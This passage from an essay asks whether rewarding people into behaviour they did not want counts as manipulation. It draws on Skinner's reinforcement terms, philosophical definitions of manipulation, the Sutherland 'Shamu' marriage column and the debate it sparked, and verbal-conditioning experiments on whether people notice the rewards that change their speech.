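# Whether Rewarding People into Behaviour They Did Not Want Is Manipulation

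## Rewards, persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Positive reinforcement means following a behaviour with something that makes the behaviour more frequent. Parents do it with stickers, employers with bonuses, and nearly everyone with thanks and smiles. Often the person rewarded was willing to do the thing anyway. When they were not, some people call the reward manipulation, while others see it as an ordinary way of dealing with one another.

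Suppose Ruth wants her flatmate Daniel, who dislikes cooking, to cook more often. On the evenings when he cooks, she thanks him warmly, eats with obvious pleasure and stays at the table to talk. On other evenings she says nothing about dinner. By spring Daniel cooks four nights a week. Ruth hasn't lied to him or threatened him, but she also hasn't given him an argument for cooking that he could weigh and answer. If he found out that she had planned this, he might laugh, or he might feel that she had been controlling him.

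Daniel is the target here, meaning the person whose behaviour someone is changing. Ruth is the trainer, meaning the person or body that gives rewards to change it. Neither term implies that anyone has done wrong.

### Reinforcement, punishment and shaping

Most of the technical vocabulary goes back to the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, particularly his *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). Skinner held that a behaviour becomes more likely when it produces a positive reinforcer, such as food, water or sexual contact, or removes a negative one, such as a loud noise, extreme cold or an electric shock. Punishment makes a behaviour less likely, and can also involve either adding or removing something. *Operant Conditioning*, an open textbook chapter from LOUIS Pressbooks, gives the examples of a teacher scolding a student for texting in class and a parent taking away a favourite toy after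 a child misbehaves.

Many people mistakenly use "negative reinforcement" to mean punishment. *50 Differences That Make a Difference* (Lilienfeld et al., 2017) puts this pair first in its list of psychological terms that students, teachers and journalists mix up. One example is a news story about a British football team whose players had to drive around in an old, ugly car for a week after a disappointing game. The headline called this negative reinforcement, but it was punishment, because the management wanted to reduce bad play. A seat-belt alarm is negative reinforcement because the beeping stops when the driver buckles up, which makes drivers buckle up more often.

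The word "negative" causes much of the confusion. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* explains that in behaviour analysis it means only that something is removed, whatever the trainer intended and however the learner fared. Negative reinforcement can be as benign as the alarm, but it can also be unpleasant. A teenager who nags for a new phone until a parent gives in, and then stops, has reinforced the parent's giving in, and many people would call that nagging manipulative.

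Skinner thought the only way to tell whether an event is a reinforcer is to count how often someone does something, make the event depend on their doing it, and count again. A reward in the everyday sense can therefore fail to reinforce. Public praise, for example, embarrasses some people, who then do less of whatever earned it. Athabasca University's *Concept Definition* sets out three conditions for positive reinforcement. A consequence must depend on the behaviour, the behaviour must become more likely, and it must become more likely solely because of that dependence. If Ruth thanks Daniel whenever he cooks, but he cooks more because a new job gets him home by five, her thanks have not reinforced his cooking.

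On that definition, some familiar examples are mixed. The textbook chapter illustrates positive reinforcement with a parent who tells five-year-old Jerome that he will get a toy if he cleans his room, and he does. Jerome has not yet received a toy for cleaning, so he is responding to an offer, which gives him a reason he can think about beforehand. Ruth makes no offer. She thanks Daniel after each meal, and her thanks influence him through what he has already experienced. An announced reward can act first as an offer and later as a reinforcer, and the two may deserve different moral treatment.

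Skinner applied the same analysis of positive reinforcement to an employer's wages, a young woman's response to a friend she hopes will ask her out again, and a psychotherapist's need for patients to return. He added that the person whose behaviour changes may not see the connection between the reinforcement and the change. The concept is so broad that using positive reinforcement is not enough to show that someone manipulated anybody. People encourage one another with thanks, smiles and attention all day long, with or without a plan. In the later cases, "ordinary social reinforcement" means this kind of encouragement. Anyone who calls Ruth manipulative has to explain how she differs from a flatmate who is merely grateful.

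Reinforcement cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs, so trainers use shaping, which means rewarding small steps towards a behaviour the target does not yet perform. LOUIS Pressbooks describes parents who want their son to tidy his room. They reward him first for putting away one toy, then for five, then for either ten toys or his books and clothes, then for everything except two toys, and finally for tidying the whole room. At each stage they stop rewarding the previous step. Skinner used shaping to teach pigeons to walk in figures of eight and to play a kind of ping-pong. With people, shaping raises its own difficulty, because each step can be small enough to accept even when the target would have refused the final behaviour if anyone had proposed it at the start.

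### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually introduce manipulation by contrasting it with coercion and persuasion. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, imagines two men who both want money from a woman named Valerie. Cody tells her to choose between her money and her life. Rick, who works for a charity, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Cody is attempting coercion and Rick is attempting persuasion, which means giving someone reasons they can assess. Neither is trying to manipulate her. Todd considers two explanations for this. One is that both men act openly, so Valerie knows exactly how each is trying to influence her. The other is that both approaches work through her capacity to deliberate, although Cody's does so only by presenting a consideration she will find irresistible.

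Coercion in the broad sense includes physical force, such as locking someone up, but the kind that matters for rewards works by threats. In *Coercion*, Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Worse and better are measured against a baseline, and philosophers disagree over whether this should be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. The choice makes no difference in Ruth's case, since Daniel would not normally get thanks for a meal he had not cooked and she does not owe him any. It matters a great deal when a trainer controls things that the target should have had anyway. Some philosophers also hold that an offer can coerce, for instance when the person making it has blocked every better alternative.

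Ruth's conduct is neither coercion nor persuasion, but that alone does not make it manipulation. Todd's counterexample is a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes to make himself attractive to his companion without prompting her to reflect on why he should be, yet hardly anyone would accuse him of manipulating her. Todd suspects that this is because the man uses no special knowledge of her psychology, or because people who go on dates expect such tactics. Either explanation could count against Ruth, who has watched what Daniel responds to and is using tactics he may not expect. But Todd is only suggesting explanations for one example, and a definition of manipulation would have to cover far more cases.

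The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts definitions of manipulation roughly into three families. The first defines it as influence that bypasses or damages the target's reasoning, for example by working without the target's awareness. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine. The second treats manipulation as trickery that leads the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or unwarranted suspicion, as when Iago manipulates Othello. The third defines it as pressure that stops short of coercion, with nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail as standard examples. Some philosophers combine these approaches, and others doubt that any definition can cover everything people call manipulation.

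### The label and the wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of whether an influence is manipulation (the identification question) from the question of whether it is wrong (the evaluation question). In the entry's example, Irving interrogates Tonya, a captured terrorist with a bomb hidden in a city. If he manipulates her into revealing where it is, most people would think he was right to do so, even though it is still manipulation.

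Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences. A more moderate view is that it always counts morally against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose that Tonya has instead decided to leave an abusive partner and is wavering, and that Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. He may have acted for the best, but it would have been better to find another way. A still weaker view is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and that in some cases, such as misdirection in sport, the presumption lapses and nothing counts against it. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of what he counts as manipulation eases social awkwardness.

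Arguments about rewards often confuse whether an act was wrong with whether it was manipulative. Pointing out that Daniel benefited responds to the charge that Ruth acted wrongly, but not to the charge that she manipulated him, unless harm is part of what manipulation means. People also wrongly infer that a reward is blameless because it is not manipulative. Cody wrongs Valerie without manipulating her, and a bribe openly offered and knowingly accepted can be corrupt without being manipulative. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion would merge the two questions. Most philosophers avoid this, with good reason, because one would then have to settle whether Ruth acted wrongly before one could say whether she manipulated Daniel.

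### What "did not want" can mean

In an example by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man feigns a suicide attempt in order to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who asks the ward to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. She does what she does not want to do, and she goes on not wanting it. Rewards are seldom so tidy. By spring Daniel may well want to cook, since a reward can change what a person likes along with what he does. The complaint that Ruth led him into behaviour he did not want must therefore refer to an earlier time, or to something firmer than his present inclination. It could mean any of five things:

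- He had no desire to cook. The idea left him cold, and he had no opinion about whether he ought to.
- He was reluctant but approved on reflection. Chopping onions bores him, yet he thinks he should do his share and wishes he minded it less.
- He rejected it on reflection. He had thought it over and decided to keep his evenings free to study for an exam.
- He had said no. Ruth asked him to cook more, and he refused.
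- He came to regret it. In June, having failed the exam, he wishes he had never picked up the habit.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires, which Todd explains, helps separate reluctance from rejection. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. The reluctant Daniel wants to stay out of the kitchen, but he also wants to be someone who enjoys cooking, so Ruth's thanks bring his inclinations closer to what he approves of. The Daniel with the exam has no such second-order desire, and the same thanks draw him away from his considered judgement. Reflective endorsement means approving of one's behaviour or desires after thinking them over with the relevant facts, and only the reluctant Daniel can be said to have endorsed cooking in advance. Having had no desire at all is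 the weakest ground for complaint of the five, because nearly everything that people learn to enjoy began that way.

A refusal is different because it is something Daniel does towards Ruth, not just a state of mind. He might refuse out of pride something he would approve of on reflection. He might also never refuse something he would reject on reflection, because nobody asked him. Once he has refused, Ruth can no longer claim that she did not know he objected. He may object only to the cooking, or to any attempt by her to influence him.

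Because regret comes afterwards, both its presence and its absence are hard to interpret. Daniel may regret the habit only because the exam went badly. If he has no regrets, that may be partly Ruth's doing. Todd describes neuroscientists who give a man the desire to rob a store and also the desire to have that desire. The man then endorses the robbery, but his endorsement has the same source as the desire. Thanks at the dinner table are far less powerful, but if they changed what Daniel thinks of cooking as well as how often he does it, his approval in June is weaker evidence in Ruth's favour than it looks. Skinner raised the general difficulty in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*. He observed that a person feels free when he does the things he wants to do, then asked, "But why does he want to do them?" (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2020).

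Some definitions of manipulation do not make clear which of these senses applies. The political theorist Robert Goodin, for example, asks whether an influence is contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it, a phrase that could fit several of the five senses.

### The seven cases

Each of the seven cases below poses a particular challenge to one proposed condition for manipulation. A single case can also bear on other conditions, because real dealings between people rarely differ in only one respect.

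| Case | Condition it tests |
|---|---|
| A husband whose wife rewards him for picking up his clothes | What the target wants |
| Rewards that the person does not notice | What the target notices |
| Friendliness used as a reward | Whether the reward is sincere |
| A bonus for work the employee dislikes | Whether the reward gives the target a real reason |
| Tokens on a psychiatric ward | What happens if the target refuses |
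| Rewards in the treatment of autistic children | Whether the target agreed |
| Likes on social media | Whether anyone intends the effect |

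## A husband rewarded for picking up his clothes

In June 2006 the American journalist Amy Sutherland published a column in the *New York Times*, "What Shamu Taught Me About a Happy Marriage". While researching a book about a Californian school for exotic animal trainers, she had watched students teach baboons to skateboard and cougars to offer their paws for nail clipping. She soon began using the trainers' methods on her husband, Scott, "to nudge him a little closer to perfect", as Today quotes her. The column was humorous, and according to TIME (2008) it became the paper's most e-mailed article of the year.

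### What Sutherland did

Sutherland first tried nagging, which "only made his behavior worse". Batista (2006), in *I Am (Apparently) An Exotic Animal*, quotes the passage and, as an American husband himself, calls it "hysterically dead-on". Because she had nagged him, Scott probably knew that his wife wanted him to pick up his clothes long before she began rewarding him for it.

She began thanking him if he threw one dirty shirt into the hamper and kissing him if he threw in two. When he left clothes on the floor, she stepped over them without a sharp word, though she sometimes kicked them under the bed. The piles got smaller. The trainers called this method "approximations", another name for shaping.

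Sutherland also learned to ignore unwanted behaviour, using a technique that a dolphin trainer at SeaWorld San Diego called least reinforcing syndrome, or L.R.S. Swiss Miss' *nytimes article that made me laugh* (2006) reproduces Sutherland's description. When a dolphin makes a mistake, the trainer stands still for a few beats, avoids looking at it, and goes back to work. The theory is that any response, pleasant or unpleasant, can keep a behaviour going. When Scott stormed about looking for his keys, Sutherland used to join the search and try to soothe him, which made him angrier. Now she kept washing the dishes and said nothing.

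It's hard to know how much of this was positive reinforcement. The column is one wife's comic account, she kept no counts, and Scott never gives his side. She also began thanking him at about the time she stopped nagging him. If nagging had been making him worse, the piles of clothes might have shrunk just because she stopped. She told Ullian (2008), in *Love Lessons from a Killer Whale*, that the hard part was retraining herself to watch for and reward things people did that she liked. Perhaps Scott was responding to a wife who had become better company. The ethical argument can assume that the thanks and kisses worked, since nobody would object to them otherwise.

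Once the techniques had worked, Sutherland told Scott about them. By her account, he was amused rather than offended, and he picked up the terminology. Some time later she got braces on her teeth and complained often and loudly about the pain. One morning Scott responded to her complaints with a blank look and didn't even nod. She lost momentum and was walking away when she realised what he was doing and asked whether he was giving her an L.R.S. He said nothing, then finally smiled.

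Scott's amusement at the end suggests that he had no deep objection to the method. But it came after the habit had formed, when there was little left to object to, so it doesn't prove that no harm was done, as readers tend to assume. His own use of the technique is arguably harder to defend than hers, because someone who complains of pain usually wants to be heard, while few people particularly want to keep their shirts on the floor.

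### Reluctance and settled limits

In 2012 the column set off an argument online. One critic objected to a wife using affection to get her husband to do things he does not want to do. The critic accepted influence in general, but not kisses given out like dog treats to get around limits the couple had already negotiated.

Somebody asked this critic about a wife who asks her husband to collect a prescription. He doesn't want to go, but he does, and she thanks him, which presumably makes him more likely to run the next errand he doesn't want to run. The critic saw nothing wrong with this if the husband approved of going and merely felt disinclined, because he was being kind and it would be rude of her not to thank him. But if he had concluded on reflection that he should not go, and went anyway, the critic thought he was being weak and her thanks would encourage him to give in against his own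 judgement.

The critic relies on the difference between reluctance and rejection. Nothing in the column suggests that Scott had considered where to put his clothes and chosen the floor. Most people who drop their clothes there do it because it is easy and they aren't thinking about it. One of Sutherland's defenders argued that such a man may well approve of using the hamper but not care enough to do the dull work of changing a habit. By rewarding him, his wife does some of that work for him.

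The same defender conceded that an agreement would change the case. If the couple had agreed, after many quarrels, that his side of the bedroom was his own business, Sutherland would be using kisses to go back on her word without having to say so. Her husband could hardly hold her to the agreement, because she would never have openly broken it.

### Rewards that follow a choice

A different defence was that a reward comes after something the person has already chosen to do. Sutherland kisses Scott after he has thrown both shirts in the hamper. She doesn't offer the kiss in advance, and nobody makes him throw the shirts in.

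This is true of any single evening, and it rules out some complaints, such as that the first kiss induced the act that earned it. But a reward counts as reinforcement only because of its effect on later behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that Scott at first leaves his shirt on the floor nine nights in ten, and that each kiss cuts the chance of this by a tenth of its current value. After ten kisses he leaves it there about three nights in ten. He freely chose each of the ten acts that earned a kiss, but the kisses still changed his behaviour.

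Shaping makes the difficulty worse. Imagine a wife who wants her husband to leave his football club. He loves the club and has told her he means to stay. At first she is especially warm when he comes home early after a match. Once he does that regularly, she saves her warmth for the weeks when he skips training, and later for the weekends when he misses a match. By the next season he has left. Every reward followed something he chose to do, as it did when Scott picked up his shirts. If that were enough to show that Sutherland didn't manipulate Scott, it would also show that this wife didn't manipulate her husband.

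The two husbands differ in where the steps were leading and whether they could see it. Scott had heard the nagging, so he almost certainly knew that his wife wanted all his clothes in the hamper, and he had probably never objected to that in principle. The footballer had already said no to the final result, but none of the steps looked big enough to refuse again.

After a week of kisses, Scott may well expect another and pick up his clothes partly to get it. The kiss then works like an unstated offer. This helps Sutherland in one way, because he can ask himself whether the kiss is worth the trouble. But it also means her defender can no longer say that he would have chosen to pick up his clothes anyway.

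### A test for unwanted results

Another participant pressed the critic on whether the objection was that someone had manipulated him or that he had ended up in a state he did not want.

A person can have either complaint without the other. If the footballer had gradually left his club because his friends moved away and evenings at home were pleasant, he would have lost the same thing, but nobody would be to blame. A husband who has always wished he were tidier might discover that his wife had been rewarding him with kisses for months to make him pick up his clothes. He could resent her method even though he got the result he hoped for.

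The critic answered with a test of whether the person would prefer the status quo with the new behaviour to the status quo alone. By this test, Scott's wife may encourage him to use the hamper if he would rather live as he does now and also use it, but she should leave him alone if he would rather not use it.

The test has to apply to Scott as he was before the first kiss, because afterwards her rewards have partly shaped his answer. He also has to know the relevant facts, since a man who has never noticed who picks up his clothes may think that leaving them on the floor makes no work for anyone.

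Even so, the test covers only the complaint about results. A wife could pass it while lying to her husband every day, as long as he was glad of the habit she was instilling. She could also fail it when he has no fair complaint, because people sometimes prefer not to do what they owe. If Scott had promised to do the laundry but would rather not, that preference would hardly make it wrong for his wife to reward him for keeping the promise. The test is best used to find out whether the rewards led to a result he did not want.

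### The act alone and the act with the reward

As the critic words it, the test compares Scott's life now with the same life plus picking up clothes. It leaves his reward, the kisses, out of both sides, and that omission can decide the result.

Suppose that picking up his clothes makes Scott 2 units worse off by his own standards, that a kiss makes him 3 units better off, and that he gets a kiss only on evenings when he picks them up.

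| What happens in the evening | Value to Scott |
|---|---|
| Clothes on the floor, no kiss | 0 |
| Clothes in the hamper, no kiss | −2 |
| Clothes in the hamper, then a kiss | +1 |

The husband won't pick up his clothes for nothing, because −2 is worse than 0, but he prefers picking them up and getting a kiss, because +1 is better than 0. By the critic's test, his wife should leave him alone, yet he is better off by his own judgment if she rewards him.

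There is a good case for letting the combined preference count. Hardly anyone would do their job for nothing, and an employee who takes on a tedious task for a bonus is not acting against their will in any sense that matters. If only the preference about the act itself counted, nearly every wage would be suspect. A kiss is also a real benefit, and it would be strange to judge how Scott's life is going without counting something he enjoys.

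But the figure of +1 depends on his getting the kiss. If Sutherland kisses him on a fraction *q* of the evenings when he tidies up, tidying is worth 3*q* − 2 to him per evening on average, which is positive only when *q* is more than two thirds. If she kisses him every other time, he loses an average of half a unit an evening. He may still keep tidying out of habit, even though he rejected it from the start and the kisses no longer make it worthwhile.

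What he had before also matters. Suppose that until last month she kissed him every evening, whether or not he tidied. An evening with his clothes on the floor was then worth 3 to him, and now the best evening he can have is worth 1. He still prefers tidying with a kiss to not tidying without one, but he faces that choice only because she took away the kisses he used to get without tidying. This problem is more serious when trainers control more than kisses. The table's use of the evening without a kiss as its baseline therefore needs to be justified.

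Scott may value the kiss at 3 because he takes it as a sign that his wife is pleased with him. If he knew that she was giving it on a schedule, he might value it at 1, and the evening would come to −1. Sutherland may well have been pleased with him, and a planned kiss can be affectionate. Still, his preference for picking up his clothes and getting a kiss is good evidence of what he wants only if he understands why she is kissing him.

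The combined preference should count when Scott understands the exchange, keeps getting his side of it, and could stop without losing something he had before. If any of these conditions is missing, his preference about the act alone is the safer guide. In the actual marriage, he was better able to judge after Sutherland told him. The football club case is worse on all three conditions, since the husband never knew what he was exchanging for his wife's warmth.

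### When nothing was agreed

The people arguing about the column easily agreed that a wife may use rewards to help her husband keep to something he has agreed to, but not to wear down an agreement. Most couples, though, have never discussed whether one of them may reward the other for using a hamper. Hints help a little here. If Scott has let slip that he would like to be tidier, his wife can go ahead, but she shouldn't if he has hinted that he likes the room as it is.

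One participant tentatively suggested falling back on social expectations when the husband has given no sign. Rewards that bring him closer to what people generally expect would be acceptable, but ones that take him further from it would be dubious, and his wife should talk to him first. If the couple come from circles with different expectations, she should go by the set she thinks he would accept as relevant.

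Social expectations give a wife some evidence of what her husband wants. Nearly everybody wants dirty clothes in a basket rather than on the carpet, so she can reasonably guess that he does too if she has heard nothing to the contrary. The guess may be wrong, and she has to drop it as soon as he says otherwise.

Social expectations are much less useful as a justification in their own right. In a town where everyone expects women to give up work when they have children, a husband could reward his wife for turning down shifts and say he was only encouraging what people expect, even if she was strongly opposed. Even training a spouse to use the hamper is less innocent than it looks. If a husband trained his wife to pick up after herself, some readers who smiled at Sutherland's column would stop smiling, because they would think of the long history of husbands deciding how their wives should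 behave.

A spouse, unlike a dolphin, can also answer a question. It would be absurd to ask permission before every thank-you for picking up a shirt. But a husband who wants his wife to give up her job can ask her, and the higher the stakes, the worse an excuse "she never said she minded" becomes, because it would have been so easy to find out.

Scott knew roughly what Sutherland wanted and had not done it, so her case isn't quite one of silence. His inaction might look like a refusal, but it could equally have been a reaction to her nagging. He took to the hamper readily enough once she stopped, which fits better with a dislike of being told what to do than with a wish to leave his clothes on the floor.

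### Definitions that refer to the target's will

Some theorists include unwantedness in the definition of manipulation. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin asks whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the target's "putative will". Both answers must be yes for it to count as manipulation, so on this view unwantedness is necessary but not sufficient.

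"Putative" means supposed, so the answer depends on what we suppose Scott wants. If we suppose he wants what most people want, using the hamper agrees with his will, and Sutherland did not manipulate him, however sly she was. If we go by what he did every evening before she started, using it was contrary to his will, and whether she manipulated him depends on whether she deceived him. She told him no lies, though for a time she let him think the kisses were more spontaneous than they were.

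Gregory Whitfield's definition (2020), which the encyclopedia also quotes, makes manipulation depend on what the manipulator believes and intends. A manipulates B by intentionally trying to get B to will, prefer, intend or do something other than what A *takes* B's will, preference or intention to be. A must also use methods that "obscure and render deniable" what A intends.

The definition depends on A's belief, so the target's real wishes don't matter. If Sutherland thinks Scott doesn't want to use the hamper, she meets the part of the definition about his will, even if he has been meaning to use it for months. But if she sincerely believes that every man secretly longs to be tidy, and Scott does not, she isn't manipulating him, although he ends up doing what he did not want. This distinction is odd if manipulation is a complaint the target makes, but it makes more sense if the word is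 mainly a criticism of the manipulator, since someone who believes she is overriding another person's will is doing something worse than someone who has misread him.

A kiss meets the requirement of deniability, because if Scott had become suspicious, his wife could have said that she just felt like kissing him. Nagging is hardly deniable at all. The encyclopedia objects that people commonly count nagging and peer pressure as manipulation even though the target knows what the other person is after. Whitfield answers that manipulation needs only plausible deniability, but the encyclopedia doubts that this meets the objection. Applied to the Sutherlands' marriage, his definition could make the kisses manipulative and the nagging not, even though Scott very likely preferred the kisses.

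Other definitions refer to the target's interests or reasons rather than his will. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's interest. Because what a person wants can differ from what is good for him, judging by interest instead of will would change the verdict in many cases. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator may lead someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. This might describe Scott, who perhaps ought to pick up his clothes out of consideration for his wife but does it for kisses. However, Renzo also requires that the manipulator interfere with the target's efforts to respond to his reasons, and Scott does not seem to have been making much effort to do so.

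### Making the hamper more attractive

Fischer and Illies (2018), in *Modulated feelings*, define manipulation by three conditions, without mentioning what the target wanted beforehand. The manipulator makes someone do, desire or believe what the manipulator wants them to. The manipulator uses no force or threat of force, so the target could have acted otherwise. And the manipulator changes how emotionally attractive an end is to the target, leaving the target more or less inclined to act on it than before.

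The third condition rests on a theory of action they take from Aristotle and Aquinas. People pursue an end for its own sake, because it is useful, or because it is pleasant, and each motive can be influenced in a different way. You can give someone reasons to think a thing worth pursuing for its own sake, which is persuasion. You can make it more useful to them, as employers and shopkeepers do with bonuses and prices. Or you can make it more pleasant, which is the only one of the three that counts as manipulation. Their examples include putting sugar in children's porridge and playing music in a shopping mall.

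Sutherland seems to fit Fischer and Illies's account of manipulation, since she wanted the clothes in the hamper, didn't threaten Scott, and made tidying up more pleasant. If Scott comes to like the hamper itself because he associates it with kisses, that is manipulation on their account. But he might instead reason that he wants a kiss and that putting two shirts in the hamper will get him one. Tidying is then a means to something else, and the kiss looks more like part of an exchange. Fischer and Illies accept that the kinds of end are often mixed. In a marriage they may be impossible to separate, and Scott himself might not be able to say why he now uses the hamper.

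They also deny that manipulation has to be hidden, and borrow another of Joel Rudinow's examples. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife poses half-undressed to keep him at home. He can see exactly what she is doing, and he stays. Rudinow thinks she is obviously trying to manipulate him.

Jones's evening has the same structure as Scott's. He would not choose to miss poker for nothing, but given what is on offer he prefers to stay. If preferring the act with the reward always ruled out manipulation, Rudinow would have found none here. If Jones's wife had instead told him over breakfast that she would love him to stay in that night, and made clear what she had in mind, he would have had the same two options and the same preferences, but far fewer people would call it manipulation. He would have had all day to think about it, and she would not have been relying on his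 being unable to. He is equally unwilling to miss poker for nothing in both cases, so that cannot explain the difference between them.

A drawback of Fischer and Illies's account is its breadth. It counts putting sugar in porridge and decorating a shop window as manipulation, and if Scott puts on a favourite record to get himself through the tidying, he is manipulating himself. They accept this because they want a term that implies neither praise nor blame, and they give the example of two canteens that use the same attractive display, one to sell healthy food and the other to sell junk. In a later paper, *A Plea for a "Good" Manipulation in Democratic Mass Societies* (2024), they even ask whether some manipulation might be a legitimate way to strengthen the inner peace of a state. On a definition this broad, Sutherland probably did manipulate her husband, but saying so does not criticise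 her. Her critic, who meant it as a criticism, would need some further reason.

### Whether the behaviour has to be unwanted

Rewarding someone into behaviour he did not want is not necessarily manipulation. Suppose Scott hates clearing the gutters and has decided, after thinking about it, that they can wait another year. His wife says that if he clears them on Saturday, she will cook his favourite meals all week. He considers the offer, accepts it, and has a miserable morning. The reward got him to do something he had rejected on reflection, but his wife didn't manipulate him, because she told him exactly what she was offering and he could have refused and been no worse off than before.

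A person can also be manipulated into behaviour he wanted. Suppose Scott has told his wife that he would love to be tidier but keeps forgetting, and she knows he means it. She pretends to have hurt her back picking up his shirts, winces whenever she passes one, and looks relieved when he puts it in the hamper. He feels so guilty that within a month he is tidy. He wanted this result before she began, he wants it now, and he would easily pass the critic's test. She has still manipulated him. Whitfield's definition does not count this as manipulation, because she was moving him towards what she believed to be his will.

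Goodin's test might survive the example because of its wording. He asks whether the *interference*, which is something the manipulator does, is contrary to the target's will. Scott wanted to be tidy, but he presumably did not want his wife to fake an injury to make him so. On this reading, the test is whether the target wanted the influence, rather than whether he wanted the resulting behaviour.

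This reading also explains why the critic and the defenders of the column did not address each other's arguments. The defenders were right that hardly anyone has a considered wish to leave clothes on the floor, and on that point the case against Sutherland is weak. But a husband can agree that clothes don't belong on the floor and still mind his wife planning her kisses to get him to pick them up. By Sutherland's account, Scott did not mind, but she asked him only after the plan had worked.

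## Rewards that the person does not notice

Scott had heard enough nagging to know what his wife wanted. Other people may not realise that anyone is rewarding them. Two colleagues of the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once fed him an M&M every time he said something nice. Three weeks later, another colleague asked him why he had been unusually pleasant lately, and Yudkowsky said it was because of the M&Ms.

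The story leaves out much of the information needed to judge the scheme. Yudkowsky knew about it by the time he described it, but he might have agreed to it in advance, noticed it while it was happening, or heard about it afterwards. He didn't say whether he minded. He may also have been half joking about the cause, since people can be pleasant for three weeks for other reasons.

Nothing suggests that he objected to being nicer, either. So imagine a less willing colleague, Martin, who believes that gentle criticism wastes everybody's time. His team has asked him to soften his comments, and he has refused. They begin passing him a chocolate whenever he says something kind, without telling him why.

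When Yudkowsky's story appeared online, one reader argued that secretly timing sweets to follow a man's kind remarks is morally different from the ordinary practice of changing other people's incentives for our own benefit, because the sweets can affect him even if he never recognises what earns them. This argument assumes that adults can learn from a reward without noticing what it is for, which psychologists have disagreed about since the 1950s.

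### Rewarding people for what they say

In *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds on the frequency of two responses*, Greenspoon (1955) asked people to say whatever words came to mind and murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. They began to say more plural nouns. When he questioned them, they could not report either the murmur or the change in their own speech.

*Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* describes two Harvard studies of this effect. In the first, each student said 800 words to a fellow student, usually in their own rooms. The experimenter gave no response to the first 100 words, rewarded either plural nouns or adverbs for the next 300, gave no rewards for 100, and then rewarded the other kind for the last 300. To reward a word, half the experimenters said "mmm-hmm" or "good", and the other half conspicuously wrote it down. Plural nouns became more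 frequent in 13 of 14 students, with a median increase of 95 per cent.

Unlike Greenspoon's subjects, most of these students had noticed something. Twelve of the 14 mentioned the murmurs or the writing when the experimenter asked what they could say about the session. Six correctly named the kind of word that had earned the reward, and two named part of it or something related. One student recalled sometimes hitting "the 'jackpot'".

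In the second experiment, the experimenters rewarded words to do with travel or with living things, and 14 of 16 students used the rewarded words more often. Thirteen of the 15 students they questioned had noticed the reward. Ten of those 13 couldn't say correctly what had earned it, but five of the ten came close, with answers such as "biological terms" for living things.

These near misses make it hard to count who was aware. A student who thinks the experimenter likes geographical names will say "Paris" and "Ohio", collect rewards meant for travel words, and still give the wrong answer at the end. The psychologist Don Dulany later called such guesses correlated hypotheses. This student is deliberately following a rule, although not quite the one the experimenter is rewarding. A few students in the Harvard experiments also changed without being able to report the reward or what they were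 saying more often. Their behaviour didn't differ strikingly from the others', but there were too few of them to settle much.

William Verplanck moved the method from the experimental session to ordinary conversation. In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, he describes how 17 students talked with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who did not know they were in an experiment. Topics included holidays, Marxism and Liberace. The students tallied each speaker's statements with marks disguised as doodles. They counted a statement as an opinion if it began with "I think", "I believe" or a similar phrase.

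With 17 of the speakers, the student contributed almost nothing for the first ten minutes, either agreed with every opinion or paraphrased it for the next ten, and either stopped responding or disagreed with every opinion for the last ten. With the other seven, the student agreed, fell silent and agreed again, to check that opinions weren't just becoming more or less frequent as conversations went on. The table gives the median share of statements that were opinions.

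| Speakers | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes | Third ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | No reward: 32% | Agreement or paraphrase: 56% | Silence or disagreement: 33% |
| 7 | Agreement: 57% | Silence: 30% | Agreement: 60% |

All 24 speakers gave a larger share of opinions when rewarded, and 21 gave a smaller share when the rewards stopped. Some became angry at the silence or the disagreement, but Verplanck reports that none showed any sign of knowing what was going on. He adds that he once described the experiment to an acquaintance, who promptly tried it on him and succeeded without his noticing.

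The method had serious weaknesses. The students who gave the rewards also counted the opinions, and they knew what result to expect. Only one of them made a tape recording. The students also stopped the experiment whenever a speaker seemed suspicious, which partly guaranteed the finding that nobody suspected anything. Verplanck considered whether his students had invented their data and dismissed the possibility "without hesitation", because of their earlier work and the consistency of the figures.

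In 1961 Nathan Azrin and colleagues repeated the experiment, again with students, in *The control of the content of conversation through reinforcement*. They led some students to expect that agreement would bring out more opinions and others to expect fewer. Each group reported the result it had been led to expect. The researchers then checked how the students had worked and found that many had departed from the procedure or made up figures. This doesn't prove that Verplanck's students did the same. But students who knew what result to expect would also have produced consistent figures, so consistency was a poor reason for Verplanck to trust his data.

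### Whether adults learn without noticing

Even with honest data, asking people at the end what they noticed cannot show whether they noticed before or after their behaviour changed. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* suggests that people become able to report the rule only once their behaviour has begun to change. If so, awareness might be a by-product of conditioning. Charles Spielberger and L. Douglas DeNike argued for the opposite order in *Descriptive behaviorism versus cognitive theory in verbal operant conditioning* (1966). They relied partly on experiments in which people stopped at intervals to write down their thoughts about what was happening. Those who never wrote down the rule said no more of the rewarded words than people who received no rewards. The others began to say more of them at about the time they first wrote down the rule.

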